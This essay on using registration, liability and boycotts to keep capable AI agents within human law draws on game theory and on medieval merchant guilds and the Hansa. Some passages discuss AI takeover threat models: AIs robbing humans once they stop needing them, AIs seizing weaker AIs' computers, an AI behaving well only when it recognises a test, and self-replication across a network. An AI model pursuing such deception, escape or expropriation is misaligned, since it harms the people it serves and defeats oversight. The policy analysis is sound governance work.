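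They compare the moment when an AI no longer has to fear retaliation to the last round of a repeated game. In a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds, cheating in the tenth is safe because the other player has no later round in which to retaliate. In their view, the European powers that drove Native Americans off treaty land were playing a last round. This is compatible with Assadi's view that removing the Cherokees was a mistake that hurt the United States, because the removal was close to the last round with the Cherokees but not with the other tribes.

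### Going ahead without the others

A powerful member can also make weaker ones worse off without attacking or cheating anyone. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the world*, studied why states, including some that lose by it, hand decisions to international institutions. He explained that the losers stay because the winners have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still benefit if the losers left. A state that stays out therefore does not get its old situation back. Suppose it had 5 before, and would get 3 by joining and 1 by staying out while the rest went ahead. It will join voluntarily and still be 2 worse off. Gruber applied the idea to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

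Capable agents could do the same with payments or contracts. If they moved their business to a faster network of their own, the old one would become much less valuable to the people who remained. The agents could then offer those people entry to the new network on terms they would once have refused. The old network's gatekeeper would have no violation to punish, and the agents would not need to take control of its rules, as powerful members have sometimes done.

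Agents have this power only if they would still gain with everyone else left out, which depends on how much they need people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that competition among AIs raises the share humans get for cooperating, but that the value of this cooperation falls to zero as the AIs stop depending on humans, however many AIs there are. Kindness may not make up for this loss, because if several AIs each care about people a little, each would rather leave the giving to the others.

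Thompson (2025), an economist, is more hopeful. In his model, surprisingly weak conditions are enough to keep a grasping superintelligence from taking everything. If humans can flee to a rival AI, competition for them limits what each AI takes. If a single AI has them trapped, it still has an interest in what they produce. Both mechanisms depend on human output having value, so they fail in the same circumstances as the mutualism in the 2026 model.

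### Opaque minds and unequal partners

Neural networks are opaque, as Assadi stressed in *The case for AI property rights*, which makes it hard for AIs to inspect each other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to solve this by redesigning themselves so that others can read them. Those would be a different kind of AI from today's, and nobody knows whether they could be as capable as opaque ones.

But AIs may be able to check each other without reading minds. Assadi told Filan that before starting a business with someone, he would gladly simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether they would commit fraud. An AI could hand over a copy of itself for such a test, and humans could run the test too, so this method would not give AIs a network closed to humans. But Shulman's argument exposes a weakness in the method, because an AI that recognises a test, or knows that the copy is powerless,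 will behave well in all thousand situations.

Assadi's point that rational parties still fail to agree also applies to mergers. Before they merge, AIs must decide how much weight each party's goals will get, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Greater intelligence may improve deception as fast as it improves detection. An AI can choose which code to show, and one that can copy itself anywhere is harder to punish than a person with a body. These problems make perfect unity among AIs less likely, but AIs could endanger humans without being perfectly united. European powers fought each other for centuries and still managed to divide most of Africa among themselves, largely by negotiation.

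Assadi's remaining reply is that Amazon and a beach ice-cream seller operate under the same law. He told Filan that the seller takes part in commerce at a level the seller understands, and that humans could do the same among AIs, provided both began in the same system of property. Filan thought AIs might find humans as hard to trade with as humans find ants. Language alone put humans far ahead of other animals, and Filan argued that it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had every great advance in coordination. Assadi agreed that this was unlikely, but he expected each new advance to leave out some AIs too, which would then have reason to fear for their own property.

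The fear of obsolescence is Assadi's best answer to the hen example. A man who takes eggs will never become a hen, but an AI that is useful today may be obsolete in a few years and living on its savings, as humans would be. Filan had proposed that AIs could draw the line between those who do useful work and those who do not. Assadi replied that this rule threatens anyone who expects to stop working one day. In the earlier worked example, a risk of just under 3 per cent per period was enough to deter an AI from robbing humans. If AIs remain useful for about ten periods, the risk of obsolescence alone is well above 3 per cent per period. However, an AI that can move its assets and goals into each new model need never become obsolete, and Filan expects AIs to be much easier to upgrade than people.

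### Premises still in dispute

The hardest case for Assadi is a group of AIs that will always be the most capable. He told Filan that they might still leave humans alone, because doing otherwise would frighten weaker AIs, which would refuse to work for the same wages. Filan imagined that the top AIs did 60 per cent of all work and the weaker ones 40 per cent. The top AIs could then seize the others' computers and run more copies of themselves, which makes conquest more tempting for them than for people. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centres, though he conceded that how easily they could do so was an open empirical question. He also said that an efficient economy may always need small, cheap models.

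It is also unclear whether a stable rule could survive one violator. Filan asked what would happen if each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing humans, and the first robbery gave the rest less reason to hold back. With a hundred independent AIs, the chance that at least one robs humans is about 39 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AIs would police each other, which would require them to care about crimes against humans.

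He puts the risk of extinction or something comparable at 5 to 10 per cent even if governments adopt his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of that risk comes from the possibility that one AI pulls far ahead, a problem he agrees property rights would not solve. Where there are many AIs, he and his critics disagree mainly about whether the AIs will come to depend on human law before they can verify each other's intentions or do without people. If they first spend decades owning property and trading under that law, they will have a great deal to lose by breaking it, but if they gain those abilities within a few years, they may never come to depend on it.

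## The case for binding the owners through registration

The companies that run capable agents already depend on human law, even if the agents themselves never do. Courts can reach a company's bank accounts, staff and customers. The third position therefore applies conditional membership to the company, which would pay damages or lose access to valuable markets if an agent registered to it broke the rules.

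Under the compliance condition, threatening an operator's access can deter larger gains than threatening a single agent's. Take an agent with the starting values of the worked example, which gains 6 more per period inside the network than outside, and suppose its operator will switch it off after three more periods. The threat of expelling it is worth only about 7, too little to deter a gain of 20. If the operator always keeps fifty such agents running and would lose access for all of them, the threat is worth 1,350. A gatekeeper would rarely need a penalty that large, so it could start by suspending a few agents and keep the rest of the penalty in reserve.

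### Law as a coordinated boycott

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) argues that legal order can exist without police or courts, so registration may not depend on them. Under its definition, legal order exists when an identifiable institution deliberately classifies some conduct as wrongful and people largely avoid that conduct as a result. The institution needs no power to punish, because ordinary people can punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them, provided they agree on what counts as wrong.

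Hadfield and Weingast's model has one seller and two buyers. Each buyer pays a price P in advance in every period, and the seller spends c to deliver what it promised. Sometimes the seller gets a chance to cheat and save c. In a draft of the article (Hadfield and Weingast 2011), they work out when a one-period boycott would deter this. Losing one buyer for one period costs the seller a profit of P − c, discounted by δ. A boycott by the cheated buyer alone deters the seller if c < δ(P − c), and a boycott by both buyers deters it if c < 2δ(P − c). With P = 10, c = 5 and δ = 0.9, cheating saves 5, a lone boycott costs the seller 4.5 and a joint one costs it 9. In this case, the seller will deliver what it promised only if it expects the buyer it did not cheat to join the boycott.

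That second buyer has no concern for the first and gives up a period's profit by joining the boycott. Hadfield and Weingast answer that joining shows the others that the buyer still expects to benefit from the system. If either buyer fails to join, everyone concludes that boycotts are over, and the seller stops worrying about them. Suppose the good is worth 15 to each buyer and the seller can cheat in 20 per cent of sales. A buyer's profit then averages 5 per period if the seller never cheats and 2 if it cheats whenever it can. The buyer does better to join, because skipping the boycott gains it at most 5 at once but loses it 3 in every later period, a loss worth 27.

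This holds only if the shared standard protects both buyers. If it covered only wrongs against the first, the second would gain nothing from helping to sustain boycotts. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the standard must be general, stable, open to new kinds of complaint and independent of any one party's reasoning, qualities that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. A register of agents could supply such a standard, because any business could look up whether an agent was in good standing. But if the register acted only on complaints from its largest users, the others would have little reason to honour its decisions.

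Hadfield and Weingast's model proves that such an order is possible, but they leave open how one would begin. The model also has only two buyers, and both must join a boycott for it to work. Among thousands of businesses, one that ignored a boycott would do little damage, so each would be more tempted to leave the boycotting to others.

### Licences, blacklists and overseers

Governments have long used registration to make strangers accountable. Hadfield and Koh note in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects as early as the fourth century BCE, partly to tax them. Today a firm has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with it, but there is no equivalent registration for AI agents.

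Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes that suggests what could go wrong without registration. Machines in the model can make goods for people or copy themselves, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should. If the market cannot perfectly distinguish mutants from well-functioning machines, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero in every stable outcome.

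One remedy is to register each contracting AI agent to a person or organisation accountable for everything it does. Hadfield and Koh point out that this conflicts with existing law, which rarely holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent. The law also holds an employer or client responsible for a human agent's acts only within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. An owner who tells an AI agent to make $1 million has set almost no limits on that authority, and may have no reliable way to enforce any. Lawmakers would probably need new liability rules. They could instead make AI agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize, which is closer to what Salib and Goldstein propose.

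Licensing would apply before any harm occurs. Hadfield and Koh compare it to the licensing of occupations. An agent that works in law, finance or critical infrastructure might need particular training and tests, or might be allowed to operate only on platforms that monitor it. Some agents might be too dangerous to admit at all. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether governments or private bodies should issue the licences.

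Blacklisting happens after a violation, and it is hard to decide how severe it should be. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract, perhaps by accident, should be barred permanently. Long records help future partners punish bad conduct, but they can also steer business towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes penalties of increasing severity. Hard exclusion, theSTEP after the soft exclusion described earlier, removes an agent for a fixed time or number of interactions. Permanent debarment is for repeated or severe violations.

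The same work gives human precedents for penalising the people behind an offence. The World Bank barred the construction firm Colas Madagascar for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices in an airport project. In Australia, a court fined two waste companies that had agreed to raise their prices, and their former chief executives each received a five-year ban on managing corporations. Such a ban still applies if the person moves to another company, whereas a ban on an agent may not affect its owner. However, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* warns that penalties could be unfair to organisations whose agents learned to coordinate without being programmed to.

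In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose several layers of oversight for AI agent markets. The lowest layer is signed digital credentials. A marketplace might certify that a seller's agent completed a transaction, and a later buyer who trusts the marketplace could check the signature and rely on it. Above these, software overseers would watch transactions too fast and numerous for people to follow. Regulators could then penalise offenders and revoke their credentials, and the law might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. Tomašev and colleagues stress that software overseers are not enough without a wider legal framework. They also observe that no single actor controls how far agent markets mix with the human economy, so a government acting alone might shut unregistered agents out of shops in its own country while they kept trading elsewhere.

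### How AULA would register and stop an agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). In its running example, an agent called Bob manages money for a company called Globex, and an agent called Alice makes payments for Globex's bank. Today each would use technical keys to prove that it may connect to the other's system. The documents that limit what Bob may spend are stored elsewhere, and neither agent can read them during a payment.

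Under AULA, Globex would register Bob before Bob did anything. The entry links Globex to a cryptographic record of the software's identity and state. The data that agents use is also registered, along with its owner and the terms on which others may use it. Anyone can look up an agent in the public register, but only the registrar holds the owner's name, which it discloses when the law provides for that.

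Globex would also write Bob a mandate, partly in ordinary language and partly in code. A program called the legal interlock checks each governed act against the mandate before the act takes place. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a responsible person, or pass it to the system that keeps the live legal records. Alice has an interlock too, which checks that Bob's credential is valid and covers the payment. If Bob were unregistered, it would block the transaction.

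If Bob creates a helper agent, the helper needs its own entry under Bob's before it acts, and its authority cannot exceed Bob's. Globex remains responsible for what the helper did even after the helper is gone. This deals with the short-lived agents that GLEIF expects, because a company could not escape responsibility by deleting the agent that broke the rule.

Blycha and colleagues identify two reasons why nobody may be held responsible today for what an agent does. The owner may say that it neither directed nor foresaw the agent's actions, or the owner may be impossible to find because it has dissolved, died or hidden its identity. The mandate is meant to solve the first problem by recording in advance what the owner authorised. Compulsory registration is meant to solve the second by keeping agents with no owner on record out of the registered economy.

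Courts and tribunals have already held companies to what their software did. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. In a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a pricing error. The majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the trades after considering what the programmer had known. That approach suits a program that does what its author wrote, but it is harder to apply when an agent finds methods its owner never considered.

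The mandate may help outside victims less than Blycha and colleagues hope. They concede that courts judge foreseeability objectively, so an owner's document cannot determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A victim with no contract with the owner would still have to rely on ordinary law, which has not yet settled how to divide responsibility when several agents cause harm together.

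A finding of breach, an expired document, unregistered copying, or an order from the owner or a public authority can trigger the revocation of Bob's authority. The system that keeps Bob's live records sends the revocation to Bob's interlock, which refuses every further governed act. Bob's helpers lose their authority at the same time, because their credentials derive from Bob's. The notice also goes to other companies' interlocks, and the public register records it afterwards. A company that misses the notice may keep accepting Bob's credential until it expires, which can take up to a day if the credential is valid for a day. Where a sudden stop would be harmful, the parties can agree in advance to narrow the agent's powers instead.

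### Why the share of registered agents matters

These controls all act on a credential that an agent gets when it registers. Blycha and colleagues conclude that harm across an economy falls in proportion to the share of agents registered. A supercomputer simulation comparing AULA with existing controls is under way, but its results have not yet appeared.

Registration would reduce harm in proportion to the share of agents registered only if registered and unregistered agents were equally dangerous. That is unlikely, because operators who expect to break rules have the most reason to stay out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents cause all the harm, in equal shares, and that AULA stops every harmful act by a registered agent. If 80 per cent of all agents register but only 20 of the harmful ones do, harm falls by 20 per cent.

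Refusals have the opposite effect. A registered business that turns away unregistered agents is protected from them even though those agents never joined. If 80 per cent of parties are registered and they meet in pairs at random, 96 per cent of meetings include at least one party that checks. So the benefit could be larger or smaller than the registered share, depending mainly on who stays out and whether they need to deal with anyone inside. A simulation that assigned registration at random would not capture the effect of who stays out.

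Blycha and colleagues want registration to be compulsory from the start, because every wave of unregistered agents lowers the share that is registered. They cite a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a small network in four of five trials. The testers had made breaking in trivial, so the result is weak evidence about defended networks. But a model that spreads this way has no responsible owner and no central point from which anyone could switch it off.

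They acknowledge other gaps. A participant with the means and the motive can operate outside the framework, for instance by moving its software to computers that nobody else controls. A helper created outside the supported software gets no credential, but only a business that checks for one will stop it. For most kinds of transaction, the system detects only afterward that two companies applied different rules. Two companies that collude and submit matching records might escape notice. The system records who approved a doubtful act, but it cannot make that person read the request carefully. Nooriam, the company that developed AULA's open protocols, is also their steward for now.

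### Schemes already in use

Agent identity schemes in use are much narrower than AULA. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The checks vary widely across four schemes published by the end of 2025.

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for signing web requests. An operator publishes a public key and signs its agent's requests with the matching private key, so that websites can check who sent them. The signature proves that the sender controls the key, but not that the agent behaves well. The operator can withdraw the key and any website can block it, but no central body can revoke it everywhere. Cloudflare accepts these signatures as one way to qualify for its list of verified bots. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from that list, which is different from revoking a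 key.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses similar signatures for shopping. A merchant can check whether Visa has approved an agent and whether the agent is browsing or paying. Visa decides which agents to approve, so it can also withdraw approval. The bank that issued the card can separately decline a payment.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol focuses on the customer's consent. Signed records called mandates show what the customer authorised and what the agent is buying, which gives the parties evidence if they later disagree. The merchant, the bank or the company that holds the customer's payment details can each refuse a transaction, so the protocol has no single gatekeeper.

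ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, goes furthest in removing the gatekeeper. Anyone can register an agent, and others can post feedback about its work. Whoever holds the agent's token controls its entry, and no authority can remove the agent for misconduct. The entry need not name a legal person, so a cheated customer may have nobody to sue, even if the agent has a long record of complaints.

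Specifications show who could exclude an agent, but not how often anyone has done so. This matters because an exclusion can deter other operators only if they hear about it, as they could with Perplexity's.

States have done less so far. Blycha and colleagues report that no national digital identity system in force covers AI agents, though Estonia is testing identity codes for them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register them in a database, but registration does not limit what the system does afterwards.

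### When the threat to operators fails

Penalizing an operator changes an agent's conduct only to the extent that the operator can influence that conduct. Suppose an agent causes harm of 100 in 10 per cent of its jobs, and the courts catch the operator half the time and make it pay in full. The operator expects to pay 5 per job. If better limits on the agent would reduce the rate of harm to 2 per cent, the operator would expect to pay only 1, so it will spend up to 4 per job on those limits. But if the operator can't change the rate, it can only decide whether to use the agent, and it will use the agent for any job that earns more than 5, even though the average harm per job is 10.

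If liability depends on how much control an operator exercises, the operator can reduce its liability by exercising less, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in work cited by Blycha and colleagues. Strict liability, which applies whether or not the operator was at fault, would remove that incentive. But Blycha and colleagues worry that it would also discourage the use of agents unless operators had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. The existing rules are being tested in a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Penalising owners would also become ineffective if companies gave up control of their agents so that the agents could merge with others, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument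 suggests they might.

The operator must also have enough to lose. If a violation earns the operator 20 and courts catch half of all violations, a fine has to exceed 40 to deter it. A company with assets of 10 can expect to lose no more than 5, so it would go ahead. Owners could deliberately set up such a company for each agent. Blycha and colleagues describe a tiered scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that addresses this by requiring a surety bond at the highest level of registration. The bond works like the forfeitable deposit described earlier. A bond of a little over 40 would be enough here, but it would burden a small operator far more than a large one. Personal bans like those in the Australian case cost honest operators less, but they only work on people a court can identify and reach.

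Finally, operators have to gain more from registering than from staying unregistered. Checks, bonds and delays reduce the value of the registered market. If that market is worth 10 per period to an operator but registration costs 3, the operator does better in an unregistered market worth 8. Banning transactions with unregistered agents would make the outside market less valuable, but only where the ban applies.

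Blycha and colleagues expect this gap to close gradually as more businesses join and refuse to sell computing power, data or payment services to unregistered agents. That should work well against an agent that needs many partners, but one that needs only computing power may get by with a single willing seller. An agent that breaks into other people's machines needs no seller, and Blycha and colleagues leave that danger to network security.

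## Will the others enforce exclusion? Merchant guilds and the Hansa

Medieval merchants' boycotts could also fail if a few sellers kept trading. These merchants traded in foreign towns whose rulers had soldiers, and their main defense against an abusive ruler was to stay away. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast modeled these boycotts in 1994, and *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif 2006) restates the model alongside the historical evidence. In the model, the ruler is the powerful party but profits from the merchants' trade only while they keep coming.

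Merchants trading abroad risked being attacked and robbed. Around 1241 a Flemish merchant in Boston, an English port, accused a local trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them and carried off their money and goods. About forty years later King Edward I said that such insecurity was keeping foreign merchants out of England. A ruler could promise merchants safety, but once they had arrived he could save money by leaving them unguarded, or profit by robbing them. Merchants could seldom fight back, because stone castles had made defence much stronger than attack.

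### The ruler's temptation

In each period, x merchants visit the town and trade goods with a total value of f(x). This value grows with the number of merchants until it peaks at x*, the efficient volume of trade. The ruler charges a toll of τ on each unit of value and spends c per unit on protection and other services, so an honest ruler earns (τ − c)f(x). Merchants also bear their own costs of κ per unit. If the ruler leaves a share ε of the merchants unprotected, he saves εcf(x), and those merchants lose their goods but still pay the toll. The symbol γ stands for δ/(1 − δ), the term from the compliance condition that gives today's value of receiving 1 in every later period.

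Suppose that f(x) = x(2 − x), where x is the number of merchants in thousands and f is annual trade in units of £100,000. Trade peaks at f = 1 when 1,000 merchants come. With 900 it is 0.99, so the last hundred merchants add only 1 per cent. Let τ = 0.2, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, so that γ = 9. An honest ruler then earns 0.1, or £10,000, a year.

If the ruler cheats a share ε of the merchants, he gains 0.1ε at once. Suppose each victim then boycotts the town for good and nobody else reacts. Trade falls from 1 to 1 − ε², which costs the ruler 0.1ε² in every later year, or 0.9ε² in today's terms. He therefore profits whenever ε is below one ninth, or about 11 per cent of the merchants. A more patient ruler would have a lower limit, but it would never reach zero, because at the peak of trade the last merchant adds nothing and the ruler loses nothing when he leaves.

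Word of mouth limits cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each cheated merchant stays away, and so do four others who hear about it. The ruler's loss rises to 22.5ε², and cheating is now profitable only if he cheats fewer than one merchant in 225. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast show that some cheating is profitable however many merchants hear of it, as long as that number is proportional to the number of victims.

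This result depends on each merchant being a tiny part of the trade. If there were only 200 merchants, each would be 0.5 per cent of it, and word of mouth would protect a victim. If there were only eight, a victim's own boycott would be enough to protect him.

A guild can announce an embargo to all merchants. In the model, it does so with a probability at least equal to ε, the share of merchants cheated, so it may well overlook a small offence. If it does announce an embargo and everybody obeys, the ruler loses all his future income from trade, which is worth 0.9. His expected loss is therefore at least 0.9ε, nine times what he gains, however few merchants he cheats. The table shows the amounts in pounds.

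| Merchants cheated, out of 1,000 | Ruler's gain | Loss if only victims stay away | Loss if five stay away per victim | Expected loss from a guild embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.36 | 9 | 180 |
| 50 | 500 | 225 | 5,625 | 4,500 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 90,000 | 18,000 |

Word of mouth can punish large offences more heavily than this poorly informed guild does, but it fails against the smallest ones. In general, the ruler gains εcf(x*) by cheating and expects to lose at least εγ(τ − c)f(x*), so an embargo deters him if

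c ≤ γ(τ − c)

A ruler will comply only if the money he saves by not protecting a unit of trade is no more than the value of the future net tolls on it. This is the compliance condition with an outside option of zero.

How much a guild adds depends on the ruler's patience. With δ at 0.9, separate boycotts can protect a trade of up to 941 merchants, worth 99.7 per cent of the maximum, so a guild would hardly be worth its running costs. With δ at 0.5, separate boycotts cannot protect any trade, while a full embargo is just strong enough to protect all of it. Merchants who visit rarely are in much the same position as merchants who face an impatient ruler, because the next toll the ruler would lose is a long way off.

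### Why embargoes leak

The argument so far assumes that every merchant obeys the embargo. In one version of the model, they obey without compulsion because they expect the ruler to cheat anyone who comes during the embargo. He has no reason to treat such a merchant well if he believes nobody will come next year whatever he does. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but Greif finds them implausible. A ruler desperate for trade would surely welcome merchants who broke the embargo, and they would learn that he did.

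They would also find it very profitable. In the example, trade per merchant is 2 − x, which is worth £100 a year when 1,000 merchants come, £150 when 500 come and nearly £200 for a merchant who comes alone. The ruler also becomes more trustworthy, because each remaining merchant's future tolls matter to him. With 941 merchants he has to charge a toll of 0.2 before he gains by being honest, but with a handful a toll of about 0.11 is enough, so he can offer them a discount and still keep his word. Each merchant who obeys the embargo therefore makes breaking it more tempting for the others.

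If nobody enforces the embargo, up to 941 merchants could return, each relying on his own threat to leave again. The ruler would lose about 0.3 per cent of his income, far too little to protect the other merchants. The guild therefore needs to enforce the embargo on its own members. Many guilds could do this because they held exclusive privileges at home, such as the sole right to retail goods in their town or an exemption from its tolls, and expelled merchants lost them.

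Suppose a merchant keeps half the value of his trade as profit, so that a lone embargo-breaker earns £100 a year. Breaking a two-year embargo is worth £190 to him today. If the guild is sure to find out and expels him permanently from the following year, home privileges worth £22 a year are enough to stop him. Breaking a permanent embargo is worth £1,000, so the privileges have to be worth £112 a year. Permanent exclusion of a valuable trading partner is therefore much harder to enforce than a short embargo.

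Surviving rules match this account fairly closely. Flemish regulations of 1240 barred any merchant who defied the guild's decisions from selling, lodging or eating with the others, and fined anyone who broke this ostracism five shillings. Genoa organised embargoes for its merchants, and closed trade with the Persian city of Tabriz after its ruler seized Genoese goods in 1340. Three years later the Genoese merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and went home through Tabriz. His father had to justify this before Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

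### An embargo that enforces itself

*On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) argues that guilds could enforce an embargo without punishing their own members. In its model, a guild limits its membership, protects only its members and ends an embargo as soon as the ruler compensates the victims. Because the ruler can quickly get the whole guild back, he has little reason to build a relationship with a merchant who breaks the embargo, so he cheats anyone who does. Merchants foresee this and stay away, even though most of them will never receive any compensation.

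The argument is very strong when only one merchant breaks the embargo. Suppose that the ruler in the example has cheated all 1,000 merchants and that full compensation would cost him £10,000 in today's money. Getting the guild back is worth £90,000, while honest trade with one merchant is worth about £200. But the margin almost disappears if 941 merchants offer to trade. Trading honestly with them permanently is worth £99,654. If the ruler cheats them this year and then settles with the guild, he gets £99,931, only £277 more. And if the embargo-breakers form a guild of their own, the ruler may replace the old guild with the new one. Von der Fehr and Harbord accept that such competition limits what a guild can demand.

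They show that compensation was common. Bruges, the main market of Flanders, made at least ten payments to German merchants between 1360 and 1498, including 8,000 Flemish pounds after the murder of Germans at Sluis. But their mechanism also requires towns under embargo to cheat the merchants who keep coming, whereas Bruges gave or offered privileges in 1358 and 1388 to those who would go on trading. Compensation may well have shortened embargoes, but it does not seem to have made it unsafe for merchants to break them.

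Von der Fehr and Harbord raise a different doubt in an earlier version of their work, *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011). They point out that the original model may exaggerate the ruler's temptation to cheat, because it assumes that cheating 5 per cent of merchants saves 5 per cent of the protection bill. If the ruler saves only what those merchants add to the bill, he gains 0.1ε² in the example and loses 0.9ε², so separate boycotts are enough to deter him and a guild is unnecessary. However, they agree that the original result still holds if the ruler confiscates goods, as the ruler of Tabriz did.

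Guilds may also not need to coordinate their embargoes with each other. *The Emergence of Property Rights Enforcement in Early Trade* (2007) describes a simulation in which fifty traders move between five towns and avoid those that protect them badly. Separate embargoes by several guilds were enough to make rulers offer a high level of protection. Where traders could leave their guilds, however, a guild permanently expelled any member who broke its embargo, so the result does not show that guild embargoes work without internal enforcement.

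### The Hansa tries to discipline its own

The Hansa has a long record on this question. It began as an association of German merchants who traded across the North Sea and the Baltic, and later became a league of their towns. Its merchants abroad gathered in trading settlements called kontors, the most important of which were in Bruges, London, Bergen and Novgorod.

Bruges granted German merchants wide privileges in 1252 and then repeatedly violated them. In 1280 the Germans, along with most other foreign merchants, moved their business to Aardenburg. After two years of negotiation, Bruges agreed to new terms and they came back. According to Greif, the city then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. He attributes the difference to the German kontor, which had authority only over merchants who were in Bruges, so it could not stop others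 from arriving during an embargo or control those who had gone home.

Von der Fehr and Harbord follow the historian Philippe Dollinger, who judged the move to Aardenburg very effective because it won the Germans new concessions. Greif's view is that this first settlement failed. The two accounts are compatible, since a town can sign a generous agreement and then break it. The Germans had to move to Aardenburg again in 1307 to make Bruges honour the earlier terms, which supports Greif's view.

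Between the two embargoes, the German towns expelled a member town for the first time. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, the towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway. Bremen refused to take part, so the others shut its merchants out of every kontor. Greif considers this a milestone, because the towns could now punish a member that would not enforce an embargo.

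Bremen, however, had its own trading links and privileges in Scandinavia, Flanders and England, and it traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years. In terms of the compliance condition, its outside option was worth almost as much as membership, so exclusion did it little harm. The embargo on Norway worked anyway, because Norway depended on imported grain and the towns stationed ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. A chronicler recorded a famine so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends.

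The embargo of 1307 lasted two years. This time only the Germans left, and Bruges afterwards kept its agreements with them for decades. Greif credits the discipline the towns had shown against Bremen, while von der Fehr and Harbord think towns joined embargoes when it suited them. Neither account mentions a town that broke the embargo, so we can't tell from this episode which view is right. The threat of expulsion may have deterred every town that was tempted to defect, or no town may have been tempted.

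### A town that turned down a bribe

The embargo of 1358 is a better test. In 1356, delegates from dozens of towns had met in Lübeck for the Hansa's first Diet, or general assembly, and taken control of the kontors. Bruges had failed to compensate the Germans for losses in the war between England and France, and had put new taxes on salt and grain, so the Diet ordered all Hanseatic merchants to leave Flanders by 1 May 1358. Merchants returning home had to show certificates from the ports they had visited, to prove that they had not come from Flanders (*The rise and fall of the Hanseatic League*, Works in Progress, 2025). Any merchant or town that disobeyed faced permanent exclusion.

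Bruges tried to split its opponents by offering trading privileges to towns that would keep trading there. Kampen, a Dutch town outside the Hansa at the time, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360 Bruges gave in, paid damages and allowed the Germans to sell directly to consumers. Cologne's refusal is the best evidence that internal enforcement worked, because it turned down a real offer to defect when the penalty for accepting was severe. Cologne may also have expected the embargo to succeed and wanted a share of the gains, but defecting would have risked those gains as well as its membership. Bremen applied to rejoin in 1358, the year the embargo began, which suggests that membership had become more valuable since 1284.

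The Hansa could not threaten outsiders with exclusion. When it tried to cut off trade with Denmark in 1361, merchants from Kampen and other Dutch towns kept supplying the salt that the Danish herring trade needed. The embargo failed, and the Hansa turned to war.

Expulsion was also unreliable against individual merchants. In 1385 the London kontor barred a prominent merchant, Christian Kelmer (Kolmer in von der Fehr and Harbord), for paying an English export duty from which the Hansa was exempt. The English could cite his payment as grounds for taxing other members. But Kelmer soon became an English subject, kept trading and made trouble for his former colleagues. Earlier, in 1350, the Hansa had expelled the Cologne merchant Tideman Bloumeroot for suing its elders in a Bruges court. It forbade other members to form partnerships with him or even to ship goods in the same vessel, but how well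 they obeyed is unknown.

Von der Fehr and Harbord count very few expulsions and conclude that the threat was weak. The low count alone does not show this, because a threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out. Open violations that went unpunished are better evidence of a weak threat. When the Hansa again left Flanders in 1388, the Prussian towns refused to join in and received special concessions there. The other towns chose not to expel them, having seen how little expulsion had hurt Bremen. Reaching a settlement took four years, and the Hansa obtained 11,100 Flemish pounds in compensation but dropped many of its original demands.

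After that, defection became almost normal. During an embargo against England in 1435–36, Cologne kept trading and considered a separate treaty, several Dutch members ignored the embargo, and the head of the Teutonic Order, which ruled Prussia, let six large English ships in to trade. During another embargo in 1451, Cologne openly sold wine in Flanders. The Hansa responded by narrowing that embargo to Flanders itself and Flemish cloth.

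### Why Cologne changed sides

In 1471 the Hansa expelled Cologne for obtaining special trading privileges from England. Three years earlier, during a quarrel between England and Denmark, the English had imprisoned the German merchants at the Steelyard, the Hansa's London kontor. They spared those from Cologne, according to The History of London's *The German Hanse in London and the Steelyard*, and by 1469 England was at war with several of the other Hanseatic towns.

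Cologne had resisted a similar temptation in 1358, and the compliance condition helps to explain why it gave way in 1471, when its outside option was much better. Medieval Sourcebook's *Grants of Privileges at London to the Hanse of Cologne, 1157-1194* shows that Cologne's merchants had enjoyed royal protection in London since 1157, long before the Hansa existed as a league. These ties were of little use in 1358, because the offer came from Bruges, which could not replace the benefits that Cologne would have lost in London. In 1471 the offer came from England, where an expelled town would most miss its privileges, so England could cancel much of the punishment.

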